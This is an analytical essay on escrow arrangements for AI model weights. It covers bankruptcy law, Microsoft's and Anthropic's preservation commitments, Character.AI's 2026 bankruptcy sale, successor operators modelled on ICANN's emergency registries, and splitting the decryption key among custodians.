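Some companies already sell AI escrow. One of them, Codekeeper, offers to store the prompts, agents and workflows that a customer has built around a model. It cites Builder.ai, a start-up once valued at $1.5 billion, whose insolvency in 2025 left customers to work out how to keep their apps running. Such a deposit could help a business rebuild on another model, but it doesn't preserve the old model if someone else owns it. Codekeeper says a deposit can include weights, but a company that builds on GPT or Claude has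 no weights to deposit. Meeker describes the same problem in ordinary software, where a distributor usually can't promise its customers the source code of a component licensed from another firm.

### The nearest precedents

No frontier developer appears to have announced a deposit of weights that users could claim. Two commitments from 2025 come closest.

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to store backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland. If a court required the company to suspend its cloud services in Europe, European partners would have the legal right to use the code to keep them running. This plan has most of the elements of escrow, including a release condition and a licence, though Microsoft didn't say that an independent agent would hold the copies. The pledge covers "our code" and doesn't mention AI model weights.

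It is unclear whether the repository exists yet. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) still said it "will store" the copies, and *One year on*, the company's progress report two months later (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), doesn't mention them. The report cites a partnership with Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary building a Microsoft-based cloud for the German public sector. A memorandum gives Delos the right to use the necessary code if a non-European government restricts Microsoft's services, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running*.

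A named operator such as Delos is more useful than a repository because it has German data centres and staff. But Arvato Systems, a partner in the German cloud, points out that much of a cloud's security depends on automatically sharing information about attacks elsewhere. An operator cut off from Microsoft might lose those warnings. A company that took over an AI model would have the same problem with new jailbreaks.

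Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as it exists, so that it can bring old models back. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process. According to The Decoder, Opus 3 was popular, so Anthropic made an exception to its usual practice of shutting retired models down entirely, but it made no similar commitment for later models.

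Preserving a model doesn't give anyone a right to use it. No outside agent holds a copy of Anthropic's weights for users, and no event obliges the company to release one. Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights would also lapse if the company ceased to exist, when users would have nobody else to turn to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests that Anthropic could arrange for others to take over custody. Otherwise, a bankruptcy court could sell the weights along with the company's other assets.

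### What bankruptcy law gives a licensee

A company that goes bankrupt in the United States usually enters Chapter 7 or Chapter 11. Under Chapter 7, it closes and a trustee sells what it owns. Under Chapter 11, it keeps operating while it reorganises its debts or looks for a buyer. Either filing triggers an automatic stay, which stops creditors and customers from seizing the company's property, including its intellectual property.

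The bankrupt company can also reject contracts that neither side has finished performing. In 1985 a federal appeals court let a metal-finishing company reject a licence it had sold to Lubrizol, which lost the right to use a coating process it had paid for. Technology companies protested, and in 1988 Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. A licensee can now keep using the intellectual property after a rejection if it pays the royalties. It also keeps its rights under supplementary agreements, which should include escrow agreements, according to Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009).

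These rights cover the technology only as it stood on the day of the bankruptcy filing, according to the law firm Fish & Richardson. Another firm, Finnegan, says the bankrupt licensor no longer owes maintenance, support or new releases. A factory that already knows how to use a licensed coating process may be able to continue without them, but a chatbot subscriber could lose access because she has no copy of the model and the provider no longer has to run one for her. A court might also treat her subscription as a contract for a service rather than a licence of intellectual property, in which case section 365(n) wouldn't help her.

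Escrow gives a licensee a copy of the licensed material to use. Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code forbids the trustee to interfere with a contractual right to obtain the intellectual property from another entity, such as an escrow agent. However, bankruptcy law generally overrides clauses that end or change a contract merely because one party has gone bankrupt, so a release condition that depends on the filing alone is open to challenge. Guidance from VITA, Virginia's state technology agency, recommends stating that the escrow agreement is "supplementary to" the licence and using release conditions such as the end of business operations.

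### What happened to Character.AI's users

Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, filed for Chapter 11 on October 12, 2026, after lawsuits over harm to young users. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the service and their subscriptions would continue for the time being, and that they could export or delete their data. If no suitable buyer appeared, the platform would close. A sale was uncertain, since the company's court filings described a business that was unsustainable even without its legal costs, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026).

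On December 2, Character.ai announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won its brand, apps and AI models with a bid of over $32 million. About $24.7 million of that was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for other assets, including a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. As of December 5, both deals still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was scheduled for December 7 and 8.

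If the court approves the sale, adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Under-18s' accounts and their data will not transfer. For most users this is much better than closure, but it depended on a bidder wanting to run the service, because users had no right to the models themselves.

Users also didn't choose the new owner. Smirks and Pangs was a day old when Character.AI selected it as the opening bidder for the app, and Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge insisted on disclosure, and the backer was an investment firm, Octave Advisors, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Forty-two state attorneys general moved to block the sale of data that they said included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them held by minors.

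The US Trustee, who oversees bankruptcy cases for the Justice Department, had earlier asked for an ombudsman to advise the court on users' privacy. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but didn't require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). A group of states also set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. None of them appeared in the draft contract, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew whether the company had been entitled to use the data behind its models.

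Character.AI replied that it was not selling to a data buyer, and that the chats had to move with the platform so people could continue them. That is true, but the transfer also gives intimate conversations to a company users had never heard of when they wrote them. An escrow agreement could name the successor in advance and let users choose at signup whether their history follows the model or is deleted.

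### Publication, delivery or a successor

An escrow agent could release a model by publishing the weights, giving each customer a copy, or transferring everything to one vetted company that runs the model as a service.

| Safeguard | Publication | Delivery to each customer | Vetted successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Anyone can remove them | Each customer can remove them | Survive |
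| Classifiers | Anyone can leave them out | Each customer decides | Survive if the deposit includes them |
| Monitoring across sessions and accounts | Lost | Left to each customer | Survives if the successor has the staff |
| Identity checks and tiered access | Lost | The agent can check customers only before delivery | Survive |
| Suspension of accounts | Lost | Each customer can suspend its own users | Survives, including old bans if the records transfer |
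| Updating or withdrawing the model | Old copies remain | Depends on each customer | Survives |
| Custody of the weights | Lost | Spread across every customer | Survives, with a new custodian |

Publishing the model gives users the most control and costs the least, so it suits an old model that can do little harm. But nobody can reverse publication, and the work of checking and monitoring users passes to download sites and deployers, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A developer that no longer exists also can't issue a corrected version.

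Traditional escrow delivers a copy of the software to each customer. This works for payroll software because a leak mainly threatens the supplier's profits. If a dangerous model were delivered to 500 customers, a thief would only need to steal it from the one with the weakest security. Sealed hardware would reduce that risk, but someone would have to keep running the key server after the developer had gone.

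All seven safeguards require one operator to control the weights, the traffic and the accounts, and only a successor keeps that arrangement in place. The internet's domain name system already has such successors. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, oversees the registries that manage all the names under an ending such as .desi. It has five-year contracts with three organisations that can take over a failing registry's critical functions, according to ICANN's *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)*. ICANN declares the emergency and aims to resolve it within 12 months. The temporary operator sees the same data as the old one but provides only five functions, not extras such as web hosting. Registries deposit their data every day, and the copies are verified with checksums, according to *Registry Resilience Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity*.

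The scheme has handled real failures. In 2023, the company that ran .desi asked to give up the domain, and ICANN called in an emergency operator to keep nearly 1,900 names working (ICANN, 2023). In 2024, ICANN did the same for .nowruz after one of its registry's services exceeded the permitted downtime (ICANN, 2024).

Registries are cheap to run, however. When the scheme began, each applicant had to secure between $18,000 and $300,000 per ending, enough to pay an emergency operator for up to three years, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN tests emergency registry with dead dot-brand*. An AI model would need far more. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a successor rents 200 chips at $3 an hour and employs 20 people at $300,000 each:

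- chips: 200 × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $5.3 million a year
- staff: 20 × $300,000 = $6 million a year

The total is about $11.3 million a year, or $34 million over three years, more than 100 times ICANN's largest reserve. With 100,000 subscribers, each would pay about $113 a year, which many would accept, but with 2,000, each would pay over $5,600. A successor is therefore realistic for a popular model but not for every old version that some users still want.

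The successor also has to protect the weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes frontier developers' commitments to secure their weights against increasingly capable thieves, and a successor would have to meet the same standard. This is hard even for the developers, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks protecting weights from the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. The best candidates are probably the cloud companies that already serve a developer's models, because they have the hardware and some of the experience. A rival developer could also take over, but it could learn from the weights and might prefer to move the customers to its own model.

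### Which events should trigger a release?

Insolvency is the easiest case for release to justify, but release should wait until the service has stopped, or until the company has decided to close it and no buyer has agreed to keep it open. A bankruptcy filing alone should not be enough. Character.AI kept running after it filed, and an immediate release might have driven away the buyer who offered to continue it. The money for the successor should be set aside beforehand, out of creditors' reach. ICANN required registries to obtain credit or put cash in escrow for this purpose.

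Retirement is harder to cover than failure, because the developer still exists and may not want its old model competing with its new one. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT while still selling programmers access to it. An agreement could require the developer either to keep the model available at a price that covers its costs or to let a successor provider do so. Like any guarantee of access, the agreement would need a safety exception, and an outside reviewer could confirm that the exception applies. Developers have little reason to accept such terms from individual subscribers, but a government or a large corporate customer might be able to negotiate them.

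A price rise is a poor reason to release a model from escrow. If a subscription goes from $20 to $30 a month, an escrow agent can't easily tell whether the provider is covering higher costs or exploiting customers who can't leave. The provider would dispute the release, and customers would pay the higher price while they waited for a decision. A contract that caps price increases for a fixed period deals with the problem more directly.

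Escrow can't reliably protect users from a government order, the event Microsoft's European plan was designed for. A successor in the same country would have to obey the order too, and a successor abroad might still be bound by US export controls, which can apply to American technology overseas. The escrow's release condition could also be worded too narrowly to cover the order. Microsoft's 2025 pledge refers to a suspension required by a court, while the order that stopped Fable 5 was a letter from a government department.

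A stronger objection is that moving a dangerous model abroad defeats the purpose of the order if the government is right that the model has a serious weakness. Safety orders should therefore not trigger a release, and users who think an order is mistaken need a court that can overturn it. AI developers would do better to copy Microsoft's other promise, to fight any suspension order in court.

### Splitting the key among five custodians

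A single escrow agent can lose the deposit, leak it or refuse to release it. The developer can reduce all three risks by encrypting the weights and splitting the decryption key among several custodians. One standard method hides the key k in a quadratic equation,

f(x) = k + ax + bx²

where a and b are random numbers. The first custodian receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(5). Any three of these values determine the curve, and therefore k, which is its value at x = 0. Two values reveal nothing about k, because a curve through them could cross zero at any height. (As with the anonymous tokens, real systems do the arithmetic with remainders.)

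Suppose each custodian has a 0.9 probability of being available when users need the model, and a 0.05 probability of being compromised by thieves. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes the custodians succeed or fail independently.

- Chance that at least three of five are available: 10(0.9³ × 0.1²) + 5(0.9⁴ × 0.1) + 0.9⁵ ≈ 99.1%
- Chance that thieves compromise at least three: 10(0.05³ × 0.95²) + 5(0.05⁴ × 0.95) + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

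A single custodian would be available 90% of the time and face a 5% risk of key theft, so splitting the key among several custodians improves both figures. Requiring four custodians instead of three would cut the risk of theft to about 0.003% but reduce availability to about 92%. The stricter requirement would be worthwhile for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, since a delayed release does less damage than a theft.

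The calculation's weakest assumption is that the custodians fail independently. If all five use the same security software, one flaw could expose every share. Even a 1% chance of such a shared failure would raise the overall risk of theft from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Availability is also at risk if one court or government can give orders to three of the five. The custodians should therefore use different systems and be based in different countries, and their interests should differ enough that three are unlikely to conspire.

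Splitting the key protects the deposit only until the custodians combine their shares, which they should do only inside attested hardware at the successor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a related scheme in which chips encrypt a model during training and an oversight body must supply the key before anyone can run it elsewhere. Neither that scheme nor split-key escrow stops the developer from misusing the model internally. The developer also keeps a working copy, which may be easier to steal than the deposit.
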